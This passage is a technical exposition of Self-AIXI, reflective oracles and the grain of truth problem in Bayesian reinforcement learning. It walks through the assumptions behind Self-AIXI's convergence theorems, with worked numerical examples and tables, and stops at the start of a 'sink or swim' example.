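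On this machine, a second round of the fix would work, and so would an added weight below 0.2. But in general, the rounds are not guaranteed to end. A small weight may also grow, because Bayes' rule raises the weight on $\pi_S$ as long as the agent acts as $\pi_S$ would.

The problem in this example comes partly from the formula. Its weights $\omega(\pi\mid h)$ ignore the action $a$ the agent is considering, although pulling the right lever would rule out any policy that was certain to pull left. Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor point out this error in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, and say the formula is probably not the intended definition. In their version, the mixture updates on the action first. Pulling right then rules out $\pi_S$, the right lever's value stays at 0.25, and the agent keeps pulling left.

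With the corrected definition, the fix works for any single agent with a deterministic $\pi_S$ and a fixed $\xi$. Taking an action that $\pi_S$ would not take rules out $\pi_S$ as a hypothesis, so adding $\pi_S$ to the hypotheses does not change the values of such actions. The action that $\pi_S$ would take cannot lose value, because always taking the action with the highest value under $\zeta$ is at least as good as following $\zeta$. So $\pi_S$ remains a best choice.

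This fix does not extend to agents that predict each other, because $\xi$ then has to change as well. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using a list of policies that cooperate until some fixed step, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Whatever the prior over this list, the best reply is also on the list. If the list also includes tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best reply is no longer on it, because cooperating again after a defection can now be better. Catt and colleagues leave open which interesting classes contain $\pi_S$. They suggest that a policy close to $\pi_S$ might be enough, but do not work this out.

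### Two impossibility results

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the grain of truth condition in 1993, before Self-AIXI, for players who learn about each other in a repeated game. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best policies for players whose beliefs range over that class. Two later results suggested that this might be impossible.

John Nachbar's theorem, from 1997 and 2005, concerns infinitely repeated games in which no player has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is never worse than the alternatives. The players must also gain from moving second: the most that a player can guarantee with a fixed action must be less than what it can always get by replying to the other's action. Matching pennies is such a game. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. As Wyeth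 and colleagues state the theorem, no class of policies can have all of these properties:

- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other.
- Caution and symmetry: simple changes to a policy, such as swapping the names of the actions, give another policy in the class.
- Purity: for every random policy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the random policy gives more than some fixed probability.
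- Consistency: each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

Learnability, consistency, purity and symmetry conflict in matching pennies. Consistency implies that the player who wants the coins to match has a nearly best reply in the class, and purity implies that there is a deterministic version of it, $d$. Symmetry implies that the class also contains the policy that always shows the opposite of what $d$ shows. $d$ loses every round against that opponent. But learnability implies that the player comes to predict the opponent, and anyone who can predict a deterministic opponent can win almost every round. So $d$ was not a nearly best reply after all.

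Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) instead add a small random number, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each reward. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected reward, and after the change this has probability zero. Both players therefore act deterministically. If they could predict each other, the losing player would switch actions, so they either fail to learn to predict each other or fail to act on what they have learned.

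Both arguments depend on how policies randomise. Nachbar assumes that deterministic policies can stand in for random ones, and Foster and Young assume that exact ties do not occur. Reflective oracles avoid both assumptions.

### What a reflective oracle does

Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. A query consists of a program $T$, an input $h$ and a threshold $p$, and it asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $h$ with probability greater than $p$. The program may toss coins, and it may query the same oracle. In the version that Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein use, the oracle has to follow two rules:

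- If $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, the answer is yes.
- If $T$ outputs 0 with probability greater than $1-p$, the answer is no.

In all other cases the oracle may give either answer, or pick one at random with any fixed probability.

For example, suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.6 and no for thresholds above 0.7. For thresholds from 0.6 to 0.7, it may give either answer or randomise. The original 2015 definition, which Wyeth and colleagues extend, is stricter. It requires a single cutoff $q$ from 0.6 to 0.7, and the oracle must answer yes below $q$ and no above it, and may randomise only at $q$.

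The oracle thus treats the program as if it output 1 with probability $q$ and 0 with probability $1-q$. This is called completion, and it handles programs that never halt. Anyone with access to the oracle can find $q$ by repeated halving. If $q = 0.65$, asking whether $q$ exceeds 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875 gives yes, no, yes and no, which places $q$ between 0.625 and 0.6875.

The random answers matter most when a program is written to contradict the oracle. By a standard result in computability theory, a program can obtain its own source code. Let $T$ be a program that queries the oracle about $T$ with threshold 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let $x$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes. Then $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1-x$.

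| Chance of a yes, $x$ | Chance that $T$ outputs 1 | Chance of a yes that the rules permit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Above 1/2 | 1 only |
| Exactly 1/2 | Exactly 1/2 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Above 1/2 | Below 1/2 | 0 only |

Only the middle row is consistent, so every reflective oracle must answer yes to this query with probability 0.5, and $T$ then outputs 1 with probability 0.5. The oracle's required probability depends on the threshold. If $T$ used a threshold of 0.7, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0.3.

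### Why such an oracle exists

One program that contradicts the oracle is easy to handle, but the oracle's answers have to work for every program at once, including programs that query it about each other. The proof that such an oracle exists uses a fixed-point theorem. A candidate solution lists the probability that the oracle answers yes to each query and the probability that each program produces each output. The rules determine which lists are consistent with a given candidate, and a solution is a candidate that is consistent with itself.

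Wyeth and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists using Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem applies because the candidates form a compact convex set, the lists consistent with each candidate form a non-empty closed convex set, and consistency is preserved under limits. The oracle must be allowed to give random answers. In the table, the permitted value falls from 1 to 0 as $x$ passes 1/2. If the oracle had to give a definite answer at 1/2, the permitted value there would be either 0 or 1, and there would be no fixed point. Because it may randomise, every value from 0 to 1 is permitted there, including 1/2, which is the fixed point.

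This proof does not show how to find an oracle, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that a limit computable reflective oracle exists. Their algorithm lists all queries and, at stage $k$, assigns the first $k$ queries probabilities that are multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps each and checks that the outputs so far do not contradict the assigned probabilities. If the assignment passes, the algorithm extends it to one more query and changes the earlier probabilities by at most $2^{-(k+1)}$. If no extension passes, it backtracks.

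Each stage has finitely many options, and rounding off the answers of a true reflective oracle gives a path through the stages that never fails. The algorithm therefore backtracks to any given stage only finitely often, and its answers converge to those of a reflective oracle. Nobody can tell at a given moment how close the answers are to that limit, so the guarantees may not hold for an agent that stops the search early.

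Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein show that no program can use reflective oracles to decide in general whether other programs halt. If a program could, it could also compute the limit-computable oracle's answer to a query about the program's own output, without querying the oracle, and then do the opposite. Its output would then be deterministic, so randomizing the oracle's answer would not avoid the contradiction.

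### Choosing the best action

A program with access to the oracle can estimate action-values to any accuracy by ignoring rewards after some number of steps, because discounting limits how much those rewards could add. But accurate estimates are not enough for choosing the best action. If two actions have exactly the same value, estimates of any accuracy will leave open whether one is slightly better.

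The oracle solves this with one query. For two actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$, let $T$ be a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\,\big(1 + Q(h,\alpha) - Q(h,\beta)\big).$$

The agent queries the oracle about $T$ with threshold 1/2, and takes $\alpha$ if the answer is yes and $\beta$ if it is no. Suppose the agent knows it has the machine whose risky button pays with probability 0.8, and $\gamma = 1/2$. Always pressing the risky button is worth 0.8, and pressing the safe button once and then the risky one forever is worth 0.65. So $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.575, and the oracle must answer yes. If the two values were equal, the probability would be exactly 1/2 and the oracle could give either answer, but either action would then be equally good. With more than two actions, the agent compares each new action with the best one so far.

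The resulting policy is optimal but may be random. Every environment also has a deterministic optimal policy, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein note that it is typically not computable with the oracle. A fixed rule such as "if the values are equal, take the first action" would require the program to recognise when they are equal.

Matching pennies gives a second reason for breaking ties at random. Suppose each player knows the other's program and picks the best reply. If either player favoured heads even slightly, the other would have a single best reply and would always play it. The first player would then want to change its action, and so on. The only consistent outcome is for both to play heads exactly half the time. Each player then faces an exact tie, and a rule such as "play heads when tied" would make the player predictable again.

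AIXI is not limit computable, but these optimal policies are limit computable if the oracle is. They differ because completion gives environments whose probabilities a program can bound from above and below, and because the oracle can break ties without detecting them.

### A class that contains its own agents

The solution to the grain of truth problem starts by fixing an oracle $O$. The policy class $\mathcal{P}^O$ contains every policy that a program with access to $O$ can compute, and the environment class $\mathcal{M}^O$ contains every environment that such a program can compute. These include all the policies and environments that ordinary programs can compute without $O$. Because the designer fixes both classes before defining any agent, the designer does not need to add the agent's policy afterwards. The circularity remains, but it is now inside the oracle, where the fixed-point theorem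 resolves it.

The mixture also has to belong to the class. This is harder than it sounds, because the usual simplicity-based weights sum to less than 1, and a program can only approximate them from below. Predicting the next action with such a mixture means dividing by the probability it gave to the past actions, and a lower estimate of a divisor gives an upper estimate of the result. Wyeth and colleagues get around this with a program that uses the oracle to look up its own completed predictions and divides by those. Write $\pi(a_{1:t})$ for the product of the probabilities that $\pi$ gives to the first $t$ actions, given the percepts along the way. The completed mixture $\zeta$ then satisfies

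$$\zeta(a_{1:t}) \;\ge\; \zeta(a_{<t}) \sum_{\pi} w_\pi\,\frac{\pi(a_{<t})}{\zeta(a_{<t})}\,\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t}) \;=\; \sum_{\pi} w_\pi\,\pi(a_{1:t}) \;\ge\; w_\pi\,\pi(a_{1:t}),$$

where the last step keeps just one policy from the sum. The inequality on the left holds because completion can only add probability. The mixture therefore belongs to $\mathcal{P}^O$ and dominates every policy in it.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved the corresponding result for environments in 2016, for agents with two actions. For any prior that a program can approximate from below, the completed mixture belongs to $\mathcal{M}^O$, and some program with access to the oracle computes a policy that is Bayes-optimal for it. A computable world that contains several such agents is therefore in the class. Wyeth and colleagues say that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's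 original problem, which concerns a known game and players who do not explore artificially. They supply the explicit policy class and the dominant policy mixture, and extend the oracle to any finite number of actions. This extension needs the stricter rule about cutoffs because, with three actions, the oracle's three cutoffs have to sum to 1.

Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the class because the class lacks purity. Given a list of all programs, a policy can query the oracle at step $t$ about the $t$-th program's next action and then do the opposite. This policy differs at least once from every deterministic policy in the class, so none of them can replace it.

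Wyeth and colleagues give two replies to Foster and Young. First, the class is countable, so it cannot include rewards with arbitrary real numbers added to them. Second, the oracle decides how to complete programs that may never halt, and these completions affect the mixture enough to make two action-values exactly equal. The first reply is also a concession that almost all of Foster and Young's games fall outside the class, since a number drawn from a continuous distribution is almost certainly one that no program can compute, even with the oracle. Foster and Young's theorem and this construction are both correct, but they apply to different games.

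### Self-AIXI's policy is in the class

Wyeth and colleagues apply the construction to Self-AIXI in two theorems, both using the corrected action-value. In Theorem 30, the policy class is $\mathcal{P}^O$, and the oracle completes only predictions of actions. If the environment class has a dominant member $\xi$ whose predictions an ordinary program can compute to any accuracy, then $\mathcal{P}^O$ contains both a dominant $\zeta$ and a random policy $\pi_S$ that is a Self-AIXI policy for $\zeta$ and $\xi$.

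A finite list of computable environments would meet the assumption if none of them ever rules out a percept. The class of all environments with computable predictions would not, because no program can list them all. Theorem 31 removes this restriction by letting policies and environments share one oracle that completes predictions of both actions and percepts. Let $\zeta$ be any dominant member of $\mathcal{P}^O$ and $\xi$ any dominant member of $\mathcal{M}^O$. Then $\mathcal{P}^O$ contains a random Self-AIXI policy for $\zeta$ and $\xi$. The proof uses the same query as before, with $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}$ as the action-value, so the discount weights must also be computable.

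These theorems establish the grain of truth for Self-AIXI whenever the true environment $\mu$ is in the environment class. If $\zeta$ dominates $\pi_S$ with constant $c_1$ and $\xi$ dominates $\mu$ with constant $c_2$, then for every history $h$

$$\xi^{\zeta}(h)\;\ge\;c_1c_2\,\mu^{\pi_S}(h).$$

If the constants are $2^{-20}$ and $2^{-30}$, their product is $2^{-50}$, so by Leike's bound the agent's total expected prediction error is at most 50 bits.

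The theorems establish only that at least one Self-AIXI policy is in the class, so an agent that breaks ties by a fixed rule may fall outside it. The theorems also do not show that Self-AIXI acts well. Wyeth and colleagues explicitly leave aside the sensible off-policy condition, which the convergence proof also requires.

Kim and Lee add random exploration to Self-AIXI instead of assuming that condition, but their theorem still requires a grain of truth. Theorem 31 can provide it, because a policy in the class stays in the class when modified to take a uniformly random action with some fixed computable probability.

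The classes also depend on the choice of oracle, since different oracles can complete the same non-halting program differently. This matters little for a single agent. Wyeth and colleagues consider it sensible for an agent to use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment, and the true environment need not use an oracle. They find it much harder to justify assuming that separate players share an oracle.

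### The reflective universal inductor

Meulemans and colleagues wanted a hypothesis class for agents that predict actions and percepts with one joint mixture $\rho$. The class had to contain every computable world and every world that combines such agents with a computable environment, but as few other uncomputable worlds as possible. They show that reflective oracles can provide such a class, and also propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor.

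In this construction, a query tests whether the mixture $\rho$, rather than a program, gives the next bit of the history a probability greater than $p$. Because $\rho$ is an average over programs that can make such queries, the definition is again circular. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent solution exists for every prior that a program can approximate from below, although it may not be unique. As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random when the probability is exactly $p$.

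| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a query | The output of any program | The next prediction of the mixture |
| Priors | Agents may have different ones | All agents share one |
| Programs that never halt | The oracle assigns their missing probability to outputs | The missing probability stays out of the mixture |
| Queries per output bit | Unlimited | Limited to a number that the program computes beforehand |
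| Planning | Exact, with an infinite horizon | Approximate, with a finite horizon |

The inductor's main appeal is how it treats programs that never halt. A reflective oracle can assign these programs' missing probability in ways unrelated to simplicity, so arbitrary terms enter the mixture. Meulemans and colleagues concede that this does little harm to prediction, because the merging theorem and the bound on total error still hold.

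The limit on queries has a larger effect. Their existence proof needs this limit, but computing an exact action-value can take infinitely many queries, so their membership theorem covers only approximate planners. At step $t$, such an agent looks $k_t$ steps ahead and takes an action whose value is within $\varepsilon_t$ of the best. Both sequences must be computable, and every $\varepsilon_t$ must be positive. A world that combines these agents with an environment from the same construction then belongs to the class. An agent that looks one step ahead, as Self-AIXI does, qualifies if it allows a small error when comparing actions. The membership proof for agents that maximise exactly still needs a reflective oracle.

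## The Self-AIXI theorem, assumption by assumption

AIXI chooses an action by searching through the sequences of actions and percepts that might follow. With two actions and two percepts per step, looking ten steps ahead means considering $4^{10}$ futures, or about a million, and AIXI has to search again after every new percept. Catt and colleagues designed Self-AIXI to replace this search with learning. The idea comes from game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero, which search for good moves and train a neural network to predict what the search will choose, so that later searches start from better guesses. That method worked well in practice but had little theory behind it. Self-AIXI is an extreme version of the method that predicts its own behaviour and optimises only the next action.

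### Two mixtures and one choice

Self-AIXI has the same kind of environment mixture $\xi$ as AIXI. It also has a policy mixture $\zeta$, whose weights change with the agent's own actions:

$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_{\pi\in\mathcal P}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h),\qquad \omega(\pi\mid hae)=\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)}.$$

Percepts change only the weights on environments, and actions change only the weights on policies. The agent then takes the action with the highest value, assuming that $\zeta$ will choose everything afterwards:

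$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a).$$

Self-AIXI still has to average over possible futures, but it can estimate this average from a sample. AIXI also needs the best action at every later step, which is much harder to estimate.

Suppose a task comes in rounds. At the start of each round, the agent can take a sure reward of 0.2 or enter a room with two switches. In the room, it gets a reward of 1 if it sets both switches correctly and nothing otherwise. The agent knows these rules. Its list of policies contains a policy that tosses a coin for every choice, with weight 0.99, and $\pi_S$ itself, with weight 0.01. To keep the numbers simple, we count only the current round's reward.

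The coin-tosser would earn 0.25 on average inside the room, which is more than 0.2, so Self-AIXI enters. At each switch, the correct setting has the higher action-value, so the agent sets both correctly and gets 1, even in the first round. $\pi_S$ assigns probability 1 to these three choices and the coin-tosser assigns them probability 1/8, so the odds in favour of $\pi_S$ rise eightfold with each round.

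| Rounds played | Value of following $\zeta$, $V^\zeta_\xi$ | Best one-step value, $\max_a Q^\zeta_\xi$ | Value of Self-AIXI, $V^{\pi_S}_\xi$ | One-step gap of $\zeta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 |

The self-model at first predicts performance far below the agent's real performance, and takes about four rounds to correct this. But if the sure reward were 0.3, Self-AIXI would never enter the room, so $\zeta$ would never be updated on evidence that the agent would set both switches correctly there. Any proof that Self-AIXI converges has to exclude cases like this one.

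### What "converges to AIXI" means

The main result, Theorem 18, says that for every environment $\mu$ in the class,

$$\mathbb E^{\pi_S}_{\mu}\big[V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(h_{<t})\big]\to 0.$$

The histories come from Self-AIXI acting in the true environment, but both values are expectations under the mixture $\xi$. The theorem therefore guarantees that Self-AIXI becomes Bayes-optimal in the limit. If AIXI took over late in Self-AIXI's life, it might choose different actions, but it would expect to gain almost nothing. An agent that presses the safe button forever because of a pessimistic prior can still be Bayes-optimal.

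Catt and colleagues chose this target because AIXI itself does not meet the stronger ones. They also state the result in terms of Legg–Hutter intelligence, which averages an agent's value over environments according to their weights. That average is $V^{\pi}_{\xi}$, so the corollary on maximal intelligence restates the theorem. The convergence is in expectation, not with probability 1.

### The self-model learns the agent

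The proof first uses the grain of truth assumption, that $\pi_S$ is in $\mathcal P$. Under this assumption, $\zeta$ dominates $\pi_S$ with constant $\omega(\pi_S)$, so the merging theorem applies. Let $D$ be the total variation distance between the distributions over futures that $\xi$ predicts under $\pi_S$ and under $\zeta$, given the history so far. The expected value of $D$, over histories that $\pi_S$ and $\xi$ produce, tends to zero.

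It follows that the one-step gap of $\zeta$ also vanishes on those histories, because

$$V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h)\;\le\;\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)\;\le\;V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(h)\;\le\;V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h)+D.$$

The left inequality holds because the best action is at least as good as the average action. The right inequality holds because an error in value never exceeds the total variation distance.

Catt and colleagues wrongly write the middle step as an equality. $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}$ is the value of choosing well once and then following $\zeta$, while $V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}$ is the value of choosing by the same rule at every step. In the first round of the switch task, these are 0.26 and 1. The first value is at most the second, by the standard policy-improvement argument. After the first action, replacing $\zeta$'s next choice with the best one-step choice cannot lower the value, and the same holds for each later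 step. As the replacements continue, discounting makes the contribution of the remaining steps negligible. The proof still works with the inequality because it needs only an upper bound on the one-step gap.

The left-hand inequality is guaranteed only if $\zeta$ is updated on the action being evaluated. The formula that Catt and colleagues print for $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}$ omits this update, and Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, notes that their paper is inconsistent on this point. Suppose a machine with two levers gives no reward for the first pull, then a reward of 1 each time the agent repeats its first choice. Let $\gamma=1/2$, and let $\zeta$ give equal weight to "always left" and "always right". Each policy is worth 0.5, so $V^{\zeta}_{\xi}=0.5$. After a first pull on the left, however, the printed formula still gives half the weight to "always right", which then earns nothing.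 The same happens with the levers swapped, so each first pull is worth only 0.25, and even the best action appears to be worth less than $V^{\zeta}_{\xi}$.

With the corrected weights,

$$\omega(\pi\mid h,a)=\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)},$$

a first pull on either lever is worth 0.5. Averaging the action-values over $\zeta$'s choices then gives $V^{\zeta}_{\xi}$ exactly, as the Bellman equations require. The division makes sense only if $\zeta$ gives every action some probability, which it does if the list includes a policy that acts uniformly at random. The proof should therefore be read with the corrected definition.

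### From a one-step gap to a global gap

A small one-step gap means that changing a single action gains little. The agent might still gain a lot by changing several actions together, and Lemma 15 is meant to rule this out. Write $\Delta(h)=V^{*}_{\xi}(h)-V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h)$ for the global gap of $\zeta$. On any history,

$$\Delta(h)\;\le\;\Big[\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)-V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h)\Big]+\gamma\max_a\sum_e \xi(e\mid h,a)\,\Delta(hae).$$

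The first term is the one-step gap. The second comes from comparing $Q^{*}_{\xi}$ with $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}$ for the same action. The next reward is the same in both, so it cancels, leaving only the discounted gap from the next step onwards. Catt and colleagues leave out the factor $1-\gamma$ in front of the reward in their Bellman equation, but the error doesn't affect the result here because the reward cancels.

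Kim and Lee prove a similar inequality for any policy in any environment, with no assumption about off-policy behaviour. In their version, the next gap is the one that comes after the action $a'$ for which $Q^{*}$ exceeds $Q^{\pi}$ by the most. The agent may never take that action, in which case its experience gives no direct evidence about that gap.

The sensible off-policy condition fills this hole. It requires some $\alpha$ with $1+\alpha<1/\gamma$ such that, from some time $t_0$ on,

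$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_a\sum_e \xi(e\mid h,a)\,\Delta(hae)\Big]\;\le\;(1+\alpha)\,\mathbb E\big[\Delta(hae)\big].$$

On the right, the action $a$ is the agent's own. On the left, it is whichever action leaves the largest expected gap. If the expected one-step gap is below $\beta$ from $t_0$ on, the expected global gap at step $t$ is at most

$$\beta+\gamma(1+\alpha)\times(\text{expected global gap at step }t+1).$$

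Applying the bound to step $t+1$, then to step $t+2$ and so on gives a geometric series, whose sum is $\beta/(1-\gamma(1+\alpha))$.

If $\beta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.05$, each single choice loses at most 0.01, and each step multiplies the next gap by $0.9\times1.05=0.945$. The global gap is therefore at most $0.01/(1-0.945)$, or about 0.18, which is about 18 times the bound for a single choice.

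| Discount factor $\gamma$ | $\alpha$ must be below | Bound for $\beta=0.01$, $\alpha=0$ | Bound for $\beta=0.01$, $\alpha=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.021 |
| 0.9 | 0.111 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.053 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 1 | None |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 10 | None |

Values lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1 or more is vacuous. A far-sighted agent therefore needs both a tiny one-step gap and an off-policy gap barely larger than its on-policy gap. In the limit $\beta$ does not matter, because the first half of the proof shows that it goes to zero. But the restriction on $\alpha$ remains. With $\gamma=0.99$, the gap for the worst action can be at most about 1% larger than the gap for the agent's own action.

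### Which policy's gap?

Catt and colleagues state Lemma 15 for a single policy $\pi$, which both produces the histories and has the gap. To prove convergence under $\xi$ in Theorem 16, they apply the lemma to two different policies, with $\pi_S$ producing the histories and $\zeta$ having the gap. The algebra still works because it doesn't require the policies to be the same. The bound on $\zeta$'s gap also holds for $\pi_S$, because the value of $\pi_S$ is never lower than that of $\zeta$.

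Theorem 16 assumes that "$\pi_S$ is sensible off-policy", which by the paper's definition is a condition on the gap of $\pi_S$, but the proof needs the condition to hold for the gap of $\zeta$. The two conditions differ in the version of the switch task with a sure reward of 0.3. If the agent in that task entered the room, it would set both switches correctly, so entering would leave it no further from optimal than staying out does. It therefore satisfies the condition for $\pi_S$ with $\alpha=0$. Yet it stays out and loses 0.7 in every round, so the theorem is false if the condition is on the gap of $\pi_S$.

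The condition must be about what the self-model predicts will happen after an untried action, as in the formula above, so it is partly an assumption about the prior over policies.

### How much the condition assumes

Suppose an agent's one-step gap has vanished but its global gap stays at 0.2, with $\gamma=0.9$. By the inequality behind Lemma 15, some action must leave an expected gap of at least $0.2/0.9$, or about 0.22. With $\alpha=0.05$, the condition allows at most 0.21. In general, requiring $1+\alpha<1/\gamma$ sets the limit just low enough to rule out a permanent gap.

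Wyeth calls the condition "inscrutable" and says that it "essentially assumes the conclusion". This seems fair because, once the one-step gap has vanished, the condition excludes the only way the agent could keep failing, even though it does not itself require any gap to be small.

In another respect, the condition is stronger than the conclusion. In the version with a sure reward of 0.2, Self-AIXI acts optimally from the first round. If later rounds also count and the agent ever took the sure reward, Bayes' rule would eliminate $\pi_S$ and leave only the coin-tosser, so $\zeta$ would predict coin tosses in all later rounds. The gap tends to zero along the agent's path but not after this deviation, so the condition fails for every $\alpha$ even though the theorem's conclusion holds.

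Catt and colleagues do not identify any class of policies and environments for which the condition holds. They conjecture that it holds except in some exotic classes of environments, but Meulemans and colleagues later disproved this with a counterexample.

### Moving to the true environment

The expectation in Theorem 16 is under $\xi$. Since $\xi$ dominates the true environment $\mu$, the expected gap under $\mu$ is at most $1/w(\mu)$ times as large, so it also tends to zero, which gives Theorem 18. But $1/w(\mu)$ can be very large. If it is $2^{30}$, the expected gap under $\xi$ has to fall to about $10^{-11}$ before the argument guarantees an expected gap of at most 0.01 under $\mu$. The proof gives no estimate of how long that takes.

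Theorem 21 replaces the values under $\xi$ with values in the true environment $\mu$. It establishes that the expected difference between $V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\mu$ and $V^{\pi_S}_\mu$ tends to zero, where $\pi^*_\xi$ is AIXI's policy. The theorem additionally assumes that, on the histories Self-AIXI produces, $\xi$ comes to predict correctly what would happen if AIXI took over. This assumption is needed because merging guarantees accurate predictions only for Self-AIXI's own behaviour.

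Suppose one button gives a reward of 0.5 per press, and the agent can permanently switch to a second button at any time. The second button gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and $\xi$ assigns the two cases equal weight. Staying and switching both have value 0.5 under $\xi$, so Self-AIXI might always stay where AIXI would switch. If the second button gives 1, Self-AIXI's true value is 0.5 and AIXI's is 1. Theorem 18's conclusion holds here with a gap of zero, but Theorem 21's fails because Self-AIXI never observes the second button's reward.

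Theorem 22 is about the self-optimizing property. Like Hutter's theorem for AIXI, it starts from policies $\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots$ whose gaps tend to zero in every environment of the class, on the histories in question. It adds the requirement that these policies belong to $\mathcal P$ and that, for some $\epsilon_t\to0$ and every history,

$$V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t})\;\ge\;V^{\pi_t}_{\xi}(h_{<t})-\epsilon_t.$$

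The expected value under the self-model must therefore be almost as high as that of policies known to succeed. Self-AIXI does at least as well as this expected value, so Hutter's argument applies. This proof uses neither the sensible off-policy condition nor the membership of $\pi_S$ in $\mathcal P$.

But the new requirement is hard to meet on every history. Suppose the agent knows that one button is worth 0.8 and another is worth 0, and $\mathcal P$ includes "always press the worthless button" with weight 0.1. On a history where the agent has pressed only the worthless button, that policy assigned probability 1 to every action, so its weight is still at least 0.1. The value of $\zeta$ is then at most $0.9\times0.8=0.72$. This is at least 0.08 below the best policy's value however long the history is, so $\epsilon_t$ cannot tend to zero.

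The proof uses the requirement only on the histories in question, so a weaker version would suffice. When Self-AIXI produces those histories and belongs to $\mathcal P$, the value of $\zeta$ approaches that of $\pi_S$. The weaker version then amounts to assuming that Self-AIXI already does nearly as well as the successful policies, which is close to the theorem's conclusion. Catt and colleagues say that they have not found interesting classes that meet all the conditions, and that for geometric discounting there may be no widely recognised classes of environments that allow self-optimizing policies.

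### The full list

The statement of Theorem 18 includes only one of its assumptions, that $\mu$ belongs to $\mathcal M$. The other two appear elsewhere in the paper.

| Assumption | Theorems that use it | Where Catt and colleagues state it | Evidence that it can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true environment is in $\mathcal M$ | 18, 21, 22 | In the theorems | A large class makes it plausible |
| $\pi_S$ is in $\mathcal P$ | 16, 18, 21 | In the discussion of classes and the limitations | No example in 2023; reflective oracles later supplied one |
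| Sensible off-policy condition | 16, 18, 21 | In Theorem 16 and the text before it | Only a conjecture |
| $\xi$ learns what AIXI's policy would bring about | 21 | In Theorem 21 | No general argument |
| Some policies succeed in every environment of the class | 22 | In Theorem 22 | Known for some classes, but hard to meet with geometric discounting |
| $\zeta$ does nearly as well as those policies | 22 | In Theorem 22 | No interesting example |

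The algebra also relies on geometric discounting, exact Bayesian updating and the corrected action-value. Given these, the argument for Theorem 18 is valid, but its conclusion depends on the off-policy condition. As Wyeth and colleagues point out, nobody had shown that this condition holds for any combination of policy and environment classes.

### The experiments

Catt and colleagues also compared two practical agents on five small tasks: a maze, a four-by-four grid, simplified poker, rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, and Tiger, in which the agent listens for a tiger before choosing a door. Both agents learned a model of the environment by context tree weighting, which predicts the next symbol from the most recent ones. They chose actions by Monte Carlo tree search, simulating 500 possible futures per step.

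The agents differed in how they continued a simulated future beyond the part already searched. The AIXI approximation picked actions uniformly at random. The Self-AIXI approximation drew them from a second context-tree model trained on the agent's past actions. Each agent ran once on each task, for 10,000 steps. The table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000 steps.

| Task | AIXI approximation | Self-AIXI approximation |
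|---|---|---|
| Simplified poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Maze | −1.00 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.50 |
| Four-by-four grid | 0.00 | 0.24 |

Catt and colleagues see no significant difference on the first two tasks. They report a single run per task, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary by chance. The differences on the maze and Tiger are large enough to be suggestive, and they make sense, since simulated futures in which the agent acts sensibly should give better estimates than futures in which it acts at random. Catt and colleagues note that the AIXI approximation can also reach optimal performance with more data and computation, so the experiments compare how quickly the agents learn rather than how well they can eventually perform.

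The tested agent also differs from the one in the theorem. It still used tree search, which Self-AIXI was meant to replace, and it maximised undiscounted reward over a fixed number of steps. Most importantly for the off-policy condition, both agents explored by taking a random action at step $t$ with probability $0.2\times0.999^t$. This probability is about 7% at step 1,000 and roughly 0.1% at step 5,000, which gives about 200 random actions per run. Self-AIXI as defined in the theorem never takes random actions to explore. These actions meant that the tested agent's self-model could learn from the kind of action that the sensible off-policy condition makes assumptions about.

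## Testing the off-policy assumption on examples

Wyeth uses "sink or swim", an example from a forum user named Diffractor, to show how the sensible off-policy condition can fail. An agent on one island wants to reach another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim, but an agent that does not trust itself to follow the plan may never jump.

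### Sink or swim in numbers

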